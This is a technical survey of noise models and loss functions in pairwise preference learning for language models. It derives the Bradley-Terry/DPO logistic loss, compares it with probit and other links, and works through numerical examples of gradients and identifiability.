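# Noise models and loss functions in pairwise preference learning for language models

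## Comparisons, hidden rewards and noise

Pairwise preference learning trains language models on comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks one of them as better. Training on many such judgements makes the model more likely to produce responses of the preferred kind. Developers apply the method after a model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions from examples. The method is appealing partly because relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

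To learn from an annotator's verdict that one response is better than another, a training algorithm needs a loss function to minimise. This function takes the model's current state and one verdict and returns a number that is low when the two agree and high when they conflict. The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) follows from an assumption about the random errors annotators make. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, neither of which follows from such an assumption.

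### Why repeated judgements disagree

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. For example, the prompt might be a long forum post to summarise. One summary gives the writer's main complaint in a sentence, while the other is longer and keeps a detail that some readers would want. A hundred people shown this pair will disagree about which summary is better, and even one person asked twice, a month apart, may give different answers.

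Rafailov and colleagues measured how often people agree when they compare the same two responses. In a human study on summaries of Reddit posts, volunteers compared the output of a DPO-trained model with that of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The DPO summaries won 58% of the time, and two people judging the same pair agreed in 65% of cases. In another comparison, where one side won only 17% of the time, agreement rose to 87%. If every pair in the first comparison had given the DPO summary the same 58% chance of winning, and judges had chosen independently, two of them would have agreed only about 51% of the time. The same calculation gives 72% for the second comparison. The higher agreement observed in both suggests that pairs differ a good deal, with some nearly obvious and others close to even. A useful model of judgement therefore has to assign a number to each response and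 let the chance of agreement depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

Preference learning usually models comparisons with the random utility model, which economists and psychologists developed for human choice long before language models existed. Each response y to a prompt x has a latent reward r(x, y), an unobserved number for how good the response is. The annotator compares the responses by their rewards plus a random error ε for each, and picks the one with the larger sum. This error, or observation noise, sometimes makes the annotator choose the response with the lower reward. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes the reward as a public utility, the same for everybody, and the error as a private utility that differs from person to person.

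The term ε can represent several different things. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists two departures from a fixed utility that are not obviously random errors: people may be unable to discern a difference between options of close value, and one person may hold several conflicting utilities. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) observe in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that an unclear prompt can also make judgements less certain. The most consequential case is disagreement about values. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth. This does little harm when people largely agree about what a good answer is, but when they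 do not, fitting a single reward also decides whose view prevails, and calling the disagreement "noise" obscures this. The objection is fair, and it applies to everything that follows, because the mathematics is the same whether ε represents a slip of attention or a considered minority opinion.

### From noise to a loss

Write r₁ and r₂ for the latent rewards of two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt. The annotator prefers y₁ when r₁ + ε₁ is greater than r₂ + ε₂, which is the same as saying that ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than r₁ − r₂. The probability of this event is

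P(y₁ preferred) = F(r₁ − r₂),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference ε₂ − ε₁: for any number t, F(t) is the probability that the difference comes out at or below t. (For continuous noise, exact ties have probability zero.) F is the link function, since it links a gap in reward to a probability of choice.

If the two errors are independent and follow the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero. Then F(0) = 1/2, so responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so the result does not depend on which response comes first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the cumulative distribution of any symmetric continuous random variable can serve as a link function, so choosing F is a modelling decision. A further condition, required in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*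 (Kallus, 2025), is that the errors are independent of the prompt and the responses. The same F then applies to every pair in the dataset, whether the prompt is an easy arithmetic question or a request for relationship advice.

A link function turns into a loss by way of maximum likelihood, the standard statistical rule of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Let z = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) be the margin, the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Under the model, the probability of the label that the annotator actually gave is F(z). For a whole dataset of independent labels the probabilities multiply, and since sums are easier to handle than products, one takes the logarithm and flips the sign. Each preference pair then contributes

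f(z) = −log F(z)

to the total, and training minimises the sum.

Suppose the link is the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the true gap between two responses is 1. Since F(1) is about 0.731, about 73 of every 100 annotators will prefer the better response and 27 the worse one. The reward model, the network that estimates r, has to estimate this gap. The table gives its loss on each kind of label and its average loss over the mixture.

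| Guessed gap | Predicted probability that the better response wins | Loss when it wins | Loss when it loses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.855 |

The average loss is lowest at the true gap. An estimate that is too small gives the 73 majority labels too little probability, which raises the loss on them. An estimate that is too large lowers the loss on those labels but raises it by more on the other 27. The best estimate is finite because the annotators disagree. If all hundred had chosen the same response, the loss would have kept falling as the estimated gap grew.

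The same balance appears in the individual training steps. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the logistic update as the observed outcome minus the predicted one. At an estimated reward gap of 1, each expected label pushes the rewards apart with a weight of 0.269, and each surprising label pulls them together with a weight of 0.731. Over 100 labels, about 73 small pushes and 27 large pulls cancel. The slides also note that even a reward model with perfect parameters cannot predict every held-out label, because the labels are random. In this example, the response with the lower true reward wins 27% of the comparisons.

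### What comparisons leave open

The probability F(r₁ − r₂) depends on the rewards only through their difference, so comparisons cannot fully determine r. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 103 and 102. More generally, adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so comparisons within prompts can never show whether the answer to one prompt was better than the answer to another. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ in this way. Practitioners who want a unique reward function adopt a convention, typically centring the rewards at zero.

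Binary choices do not determine the scale of the reward either. Let q be the size of the noise, so that the annotator compares r₁ + qε₁ with r₂ + qε₂. The choice probability becomes F((r₁ − r₂)/q). With the logistic link, a gap of 1 and q = 1 give 0.731. Doubling q to 2 lowers the probability to 0.622, since noisier judges choose more randomly, but doubling the gap as well brings it back to 0.731. Binary choices therefore identify only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale, as Khorasani and colleagues point out. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same point using a term from physics, noting that rescaling the reward amounts to changing the temperature of the choice probabilities.

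The common convention is to set q to 1 and measure rewards in units of noise. This is harmless if the noise is the same size everywhere. But if annotators are twice as erratic on legal questions as on recipes, a model with a single fixed scale will underestimate the differences in quality between legal answers. Khorasani and colleagues try to learn a separate scale for each prompt. Most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses, which is not enough to estimate the reward gap and the noise level separately, so they pool information across prompts. They do not claim that the fitted scale equals the true noise.

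### From rewards to the policy

So far the reward has been a free-standing function, and in the classical pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it stays one. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score highly on it. In this setting the language model is the policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of producing response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before preference training. For a given reward, the second stage looks for the policy that maximises

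average of r(x, y) over responses from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over responses from π, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 weights this penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. (Halpern and colleagues put β⁻¹ in front of the penalty, so in their formulas a large β weakens it.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

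This maximisation has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt. The quantity to maximise is the average under π of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Move r inside the logarithm by writing it as β log exp(r/β). The expression becomes

−β log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. It does not, so divide it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and call the result π_r:

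π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective is now −β KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

In principle that settles the matter, but Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and estimating it is expensive. The step that made DPO possible was to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

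r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and comparisons are blind to exactly such terms. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one and β log Z(x) disappears:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = βρ, where ρ = log[π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Here ρ is the log-ratio difference. In training, the current policy π replaces π_r, so ρ measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The coefficient β converts that movement into units of reward, so the margin is z = βρ.

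Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the true reward gap is again 1. With β = 1, the best policy produces the better response 73% of the time, which is also how often annotators with logistic noise prefer it. With β = 0.5, the share rises to 88%. The log-ratio difference ρ is then 2, so βρ equals the true gap of 1. With β = 0.1, the share exceeds 99.99%. A modest preference among annotators can thus become near-certainty in the trained model, depending on β. The reward gap is measured only in units of the noise, and so is β. If the assumed noise scale and all rewards double, β must also double to keep the policy the same. Kallus goes further. If the link function is unknown and unrestricted, it absorbs β, and comparisons alone cannot recover β.

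The substitution does not depend on the logistic function or on any other link function. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore extend it to any loss f that acts on a reward difference. Replacing the difference with βρ gives a loss f(βρ) that trains the policy directly, with no separate reward model. They prove that a policy that globally minimises the new loss is also the best KL-regularised policy for a reward function that globally minimises the old one. The switch does not narrow the range of rewards one can learn either. Rafailov and colleagues show that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some positive probability, each class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one member of the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

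These results concern ideal optima. They assume that the network can represent the best policy, an explicit assumption in Kallus's work called realizability, and that training finds it. Tang and colleagues report that the regularization these losses apply during training, which is computed on a fixed dataset, generally differs from the KL penalty in the original objective. The log-ratio form comes from the choice of KL. Kallus derives the counterpart for a wider family of divergences, where another function of π/π_ref replaces the logarithm and the prompt-only term still cancels.

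### Two readings of a loss

Since any f can be used, we need a way to choose one. One way, used above, is to start with a noise model F and use its negative log-likelihood, f(z) = −log F(z), as the loss. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO this way, with logistic noise. This approach assumes that, at a margin of z, a fraction F(z) of annotators will prefer the response marked as better. Enough repeated judgements of the same pairs could show that this assumption is false.

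On the other reading, a loss is a penalty on misordered pairs. A margin below zero means that the model ranks the two responses the wrong way round, and f is a convenient curve that penalizes such margins. Tang and colleagues take this view, borrow their curves from classification theory, and explicitly make no assumption about how preferences arise. The split is older than language models. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of discrete choice models, McFadden (1976) remarked that analysts could use the logit model, the logistic case, without reference to any theory of choice, and added the word "misused" in brackets.

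## Logistic noise, the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

The logit model is the standard choice in preference learning, where it is usually called the Bradley-Terry model. It supplies the loss for DPO and for most separately trained reward models. Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount this history and collect two dozen arguments for using the model in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

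In its oldest form, the Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). A response three times as strong as another has a 75% chance of beating it. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for the output of a neural network, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the common practice of setting p = e^r, where the reward r can be any real number. The probability then becomes e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

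### From Gumbel noise to the logistic link

The same formula follows from the random utility model if the error on each response has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side and cumulative distribution function exp(−e^(−t)). The Gumbel distribution approximates the largest of many independent random quantities, much as the normal distribution approximates their average. Hamilton and colleagues trace its use for comparisons to a psychological argument by Thompson and Singh (1967), in which an object makes many small impressions on the person judging it. If the overall sensation is the average of those impressions, the error is roughly normal, but if it is the strongest impression, the error is roughly Gumbel for many kinds of impression. This hypothesis concerns sensation in general, and applying it to people reading chatbot answers would require separate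 evidence.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, work through the calculation for a preference pair. Write u₁ = r₁ + ε₁ and u₂ = r₂ + ε₂ for the two noisy scores, where the errors are independent and both follow the standard Gumbel distribution. Suppose that u₁ takes the value t. Then y₁ wins if u₂ falls below t, which happens with probability

exp(−e^(r₂) e^(−t)).

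The probability density of u₁ at t is

e^(r₁) e^(−t) exp(−e^(r₁) e^(−t)).

Multiplying the two and integrating over every possible t gives

P(y₁ preferred) = e^(r₁) ∫ e^(−t) exp(−(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) e^(−t)) dt.

The substitution s = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of a plain exponential, exp(−(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) s), from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), so

P(y₁ preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

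Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r₁) gives 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), or σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. With rewards of 2 and 1, the original fraction is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.731.

The difference between two standard Gumbel errors therefore follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. Its variance is π²/3, or about 3.29, though Amini and colleagues mistakenly give it as 1. The standard deviation is about 1.81, so a reward gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of the noise.

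Hamilton and colleagues show that noisy scores with exponential, Weibull or Fréchet distributions also lead to exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, so an analyst who finds Bradley-Terry frequencies in paired comparisons cannot conclude that the errors are Gumbel. The theorem that singles out the Gumbel distribution concerns choices among three or more options.

### What the logistic form assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, which has to account for every comparison involving that response. Like any model with one fixed link function, it also assumes that the noise is the same size for every pair.

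The Bradley-Terry model's most distinctive assumption is that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The odds that y₁ beats y₂ are e^(r₁ − r₂), so the log-odds are the reward gap r₁ − r₂, and reward gaps add up along the chain. If annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce an argument by Good (1955) for the converse, that a model in which each item has one strength and odds multiply in this way must be Bradley-Terry.

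The same condition can be stated in terms of cycles. If three people each judge a different pair, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must be as probable as the opposite cycle, in which all three results are reversed. With the odds above, each cycle has a probability of 1 in 14.

Ordinary preferences can violate this. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C. The majority ranking is consistent, but no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages, because odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best logistic fit predicts 68% for A over B and for B over C, and 82% for A over C, instead of 75% for each.

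### The case for using it anyway

One of the better arguments for the Bradley-Terry model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rather than on noise. Suppose an analyst knows only how many comparisons each item has won and wants to assign a probability to every possible contest. Many assignments would reproduce the win totals on average. A cautious rule is to choose the one with the greatest entropy, since it adds as little information as possible beyond the totals. Hamilton and colleagues credit Henery (1986) and Joe (1988) with showing that this assignment has the Bradley-Terry form.

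Bühlmann and Huber (1963) reached the model by asking when win totals contain all the information in the data about the items' strengths. This leads to the cycle condition again, because reversing a cycle in the data leaves every item's number of wins unchanged and so must leave the probability of the data unchanged.

The property of win totals also holds for features of responses, which makes it relevant to language models, where most responses appear in just one pair. If the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the length of an answer and the number of examples in it, then at the minimum of the logistic loss, the total length that the model predicts for the preferred responses equals the total length of the responses that annotators preferred. The same is true of every other feature. A typical reward model is a language model with an added linear layer that converts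 the network's final internal representation of the text into a score. Whenever training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, the same equality holds for each component of that representation.

None of these arguments draws on data about how people judge text, which is one reason for caution. Luce, whose axiom of choice leads to the Bradley-Terry model, doubted that maximum entropy had much to do with choice. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that several of their routes come close to restating one idea, so the two dozen routes are not two dozen independent pieces of evidence.

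Practitioners have more practical reasons for using the logistic model. The logistic loss, −log σ(z), equals log(1 + e^(−z)). Its slope is −σ(−z) and its curvature is σ(z)σ(−z), which is positive at every z, so the loss is convex in the reward difference. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the total loss is also convex in them, and any local minimum is a global one. This guarantee doesn't extend to the parameters of a neural network, but each pair's loss is still smooth and convex in the reward difference. The formula is also simple. Hamilton and colleagues point out that p₁/(p₁ + p₂) takes only two arithmetic operations, and that no formula with fewer gives even odds to equal strengths and near-certainty to very unequal ones.

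If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted probabilities also converge to the true ones as the dataset grows. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) grant this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO. Responses that a well-trained model gives an 80% chance of being preferred would then be preferred about 80% of the time.

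*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as still standard in reward-model training but criticizes the resulting scores as uncalibrated and purely relative. Calibration applies to the difference between two scores, not to a single score, so a developer cannot rely on such scores to discard every answer below a fixed standard of quality.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

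Separate reward models and DPO share one loss, −log σ(z). For a reward model the margin z is the difference between its two scores, and for DPO it is βρ, which gives

L_DPO = −log σ(βρ).

The DPO loss requires four numbers for each pair, the log-probabilities of both responses under the current policy and under the reference policy. Developers can compute the reference values once and store them, since the reference policy never changes. Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

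The gradient shows what each preference pair does to the policy. By the chain rule, it is the slope of the logistic loss, −σ(−βρ), times β, times the gradient of ρ. The reference probabilities are constants and drop out of the last factor, which leaves

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−βρ) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βρ) weights each pair's update. It is the probability that the current policy, read as a reward model, assigns to the label the annotator did not choose. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so ρ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair with a margin βρ of −3 has a weight of 0.953, while a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.047. Training therefore gives less weight to pairs that the policy already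 orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the update without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

This example works through a full update with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The policy stores one adjustable score for each response, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. An annotator prefers A to B, β is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1.

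In this set-up, the gradient of log π(A) − log π(B) is +1 for A's logit, −1 for B's and 0 for C's. The weight starts at 0.5, so A's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's falls by the same amount. This raises ρ from 0 to 0.5 and the margin βρ from 0 to 0.25. On the next step, the weight is σ(−0.25), or 0.438, and A's and B's logits each move by 0.219.

| | ρ | Loss | Weight of next step | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
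|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| After one step | 0.500 | 0.576 | 0.438 | 0.259 | 0.236 | 0.505 |
| After two steps | 0.938 | 0.486 | 0.385 | 0.317 | 0.186 | 0.496 |

The steps get smaller but never reach zero, so if this is the only label, ρ grows without limit. IPO was designed to avoid this problem. C's probability changes slightly, even though nobody compared C with anything, because the three probabilities must sum to one.

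Here A's probability has to rise because each response has its own logit. But in a real language model, responses share the parameters of one network, and the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. A policy can therefore lower the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Lambert cites a DPO run on the 1B-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the preferred responses could still drift down.

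In DPO, "correctly ordered" is relative to the reference policy. The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not on which response it now favours. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one. Training has to raise ρ to log 100, or about 4.6, before the two become equally likely. With β = 1, the weight has by then dropped to about 0.01, so the pair has almost stopped contributing to training. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.39.

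Amini and colleagues instead object that a binary label leaves out how much better the preferred response is. With Gumbel noise, the probability that the noisy score of y_w exceeds that of y_l by more than an offset Δ is σ(z − Δ), so they train with −log σ(βρ − Δ) and give larger offsets to pairs with a clearer winner. With Δ = 1, a pair whose margin is 1 has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.27 under plain DPO. They tested this by steering GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews and recording the best available trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. The offset version produced all of these trade-offs with 5,000 and with 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500 pairs. The offsets came from the sentiment classifier that also served as the true reward, so the new method had information that plain DPO lacked. That information may have contributed as much to the gain as the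 change in loss function did.

### When DPO and two-stage training agree

DPO's main theoretical appeal is that it reaches the same policy as two-stage RLHF. According to Azar and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues established this when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. Preferences easily violate that model, so the result would be fragile if it depended on a perfect fit. Azar and colleagues remove this condition in Proposition 4 of their paper.

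The preference probability p\* is the share of people who would prefer one response to another. If some reward r achieves the minimum logistic loss when fitted to these probabilities, then the best KL-regularised policy for r is also the best policy under the DPO loss, whether or not p\* has the Bradley-Terry form.

The proposition is the logistic case of Tang and colleagues' result for general losses, and its proof uses the same correspondence between rewards and policies. The DPO loss of any policy equals the logistic loss of the corresponding reward. Since r minimizes the logistic loss, no policy can have a lower DPO loss than the best policy for r. This argument does not depend on where the preferences came from.

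The proposition therefore shows that a false Bradley-Terry model is not by itself a reason to expect DPO and two-stage RLHF to have different optima. It does not show that the shared optimum is good. In an extreme case, 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, and the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair. By symmetry, the best logistic fit gives all three responses the same reward. Both methods then return the reference policy unchanged and predict 50% for every comparison, when the true figure is 80%.

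The shared optimum can also depend on which pairs are in the dataset. The annotators in the earlier example prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 75% of the time each. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third, both methods produce A 59% of the time if the dataset covers all three pairs equally. If nobody compares A with C, a reward gap of log 3 fits each of the remaining two pairs perfectly, and both methods produce A 69% of the time, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Under a true Bradley-Terry model, the choice of pairs would affect only how precisely one could estimate the rewards, provided that the comparisons still linked all the responses.

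Azar and colleagues include the condition that a minimiser exists to exclude cases in which the loss keeps falling as some reward goes to plus or minus infinity. Hamilton and colleagues cite a criterion from Ford (1957) for finite estimates, which is that however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. A preference dataset with one judgement per pair fails this criterion because the preferred response in an isolated pair has never lost. If the reward can take any value for any response, the loss on such a dataset has no minimiser, so the proposition does not apply. It applies more naturally to the whole population of possible judgements, where at least a few people would usually have chosen the other response.

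In practice, limited training and the shared parameters of a network keep the rewards finite, but how they do so can differ between RLHF and DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in RLHF tend to underfit near-certain preferences, which keeps the final policy closer to the reference policy, and that DPO loses this effect because it doesn't train a separate reward model. The two methods can also differ on responses that appear in no comparison. In RLHF, reinforcement learning samples such responses and trains the policy on the reward model's extrapolated scores, whereas DPO trains only on the pairs in its dataset.

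The methods have the same optimum in theory, but this has not settled which one developers prefer. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the models whose developers used DPO after supervised training. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, partly because a fixed dataset limits what the policy can learn. This is a practitioner's judgement about data and engineering, and it would hold even if every annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

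## Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise

In 1927, 25 years before Bradley and Terry's paper, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of comparison based on the Gaussian (normal) distribution. Ali and Aslam (2020) restate it in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*. In the model, a person who looks at an object, such as a specimen of handwriting, perceives some amount of excellence. The amount varies from one occasion to the next and is normally distributed around a typical value, so this is a random utility model with Gaussian errors.

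### Thurstone's model and the probit loss

Let the two noisy scores have means r₁ and r₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and covariance c. The difference between two jointly Gaussian scores is also Gaussian, with mean r₁ − r₂ and variance s₁² + s₂² − 2c. Therefore

P(y₁ preferred) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2c) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

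Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's special cases, became the standard one. It assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance for every object. If we choose the unit of reward so that each error has a variance of one half, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to Φ(r₁ − r₂). This is a probit model, with Φ as the link function.

Maximum likelihood turns the probit link into the loss

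f(z) = −log Φ(z), with slope −φ(z)/Φ(z),

where φ is the normal density. When the policy itself supplies the reward, the loss becomes −log Φ(βρ), and its gradient is

−β [φ(βρ)/Φ(βρ)] [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

This differs from the DPO gradient only in the weight, which is φ(βρ)/Φ(βρ) instead of σ(−βρ). At margins of 0, 1 and 3, the probit weights are 0.798, 0.288 and 0.004, while DPO's are 0.5, 0.269 and 0.047. As the margin becomes more negative, the probit weight keeps growing, whereas DPO's never exceeds 1.

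The probit loss differs from the IPO loss, though the two are easy to confuse because Gaussian noise is associated with squared errors. Gaussian noise would lead to a squared loss if annotators reported the noisy reward gap as a number. They report only which response they prefer, so the likelihood is a cumulative probability. On pairs that the model already orders correctly, the probit loss keeps falling as the margin z grows, from 0.173 at a margin of 1 to 0.001 at 3. IPO's loss is proportional to (z − 1)², so it is zero at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it.

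### How close the two curves are

The logistic and Gaussian curves have nearly the same shape once they share a scale. Multiplying the Gaussian margin by 1.7 before applying the logistic function brings the two probabilities within 0.01 of each other at every margin. The table gives the chance of an upset, where the annotator prefers the response with the lower latent reward.

| Reward gap, in Gaussian units | Upset, Gaussian noise | Upset, logistic noise | Ratio |
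|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 29.9% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 3.23% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.606% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.111% | 35 |

Two probabilities can differ by a small amount and still have a large ratio. At a gap of 4, Gaussian noise produces about one upset in 32,000 judgements, and logistic noise produces about one in 900.

Pairs of similar quality provide little evidence about which curve is right. The reward gap is unknown, so either curve can fit any single percentage with a suitable gap. The models make different predictions only when several comparisons constrain one another. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Gaussian model predicts that 91.1% prefer A to C, while the logistic model predicts 90%. It would take about 2,800 judgements of A against C to make that difference twice the standard error, even if the other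 two percentages were known exactly.

Lopsided pairs distinguish the logistic and Gaussian models better than close ones. If A beats B and B beats C 97.7% of the time each, the logistic model predicts one upset in about 1,850 judgements of A against C, and the Gaussian model predicts one in about 32,000. But people sometimes press the wrong button, and even a 1% slip rate would produce far more upsets than either model predicts. Most preference datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, which makes the models even harder to tell apart.

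Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive reward models from both assumptions. They attribute the usual choice of the logistic form to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience, citing work on rating chess players. Chess has objective results and thousands of games between the same opponents, so the better fit there may not carry over to judgements of text.

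Replacing σ with Φ in an existing DPO run changes the scale of the noise as well as its shape. The standard Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.81 for the standard logistic, so keeping β unchanged implies more reliable annotators. Dividing β by 1.7 corrects for this. It also makes the initial updates close in size to DPO's, because the initial probit weight becomes 0.798 × β/1.7 = 0.469β, compared with 0.5β for DPO.

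β sets both the assumed noise scale and the size of the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this holds for any loss of the form −log F(βρ), including the probit loss. Kruzhilov also tested ordinary DPO by training Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent. The initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, higher than at β = 0.01 (0.54) or at much smaller values. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel the effect on step size for the usual values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2. They do not correct the noise scale, so comparing the two links at the same β would still be unfair.

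### Reasons to prefer the Gaussian

The usual argument for Gaussian noise is the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small, independent influences is approximately normal even if the individual influences are not. A reader's judgment of an answer may well combine small reactions to tone, length, clarity and layout. But it may also depend on a single fabricated quotation, and the theorem does not justify assuming Gaussian noise when one influence outweighs the rest.

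A better argument for Gaussian noise is that sums and differences of Gaussian variables remain Gaussian, so Thurstone's general formula can give each response its own variance. The difference between two Gumbel errors with different scales has no comparably simple formula.

Suppose A is an experimental poem that divides its readers, with a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. B and C are conventional poems with means of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.2. With independent Gaussian errors, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 96% of the time, and A beats C only 69% of the time. A has a higher mean than B but beats C less often. A model with one fixed link function cannot produce this pattern, because it would make the response with the higher reward beat C at least as often. Even with unequal variances, the response with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so Gaussian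 errors cannot explain majority cycles.

The covariance term accounts for similar responses being easier to compare. If two answers are identical except for an arithmetic mistake in one, a reader's dislike of their shared style applies to both and cancels in the comparison. With a reward gap of 0.5 and an error variance of 1 for each answer, the better answer has a 64% chance of winning if the errors are independent and an 87% chance if their correlation is 0.9. If every pair had the same correlation, it would only change the unit of reward.

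Annotators can differ in reliability too. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) adapts both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models to students who rank one another's work, and estimates each grader's reliability along with the grades. Both errors in a comparison come from the same annotator, so dividing the reward gap by that annotator's noise scale works as well in a logistic model as in a Gaussian one.

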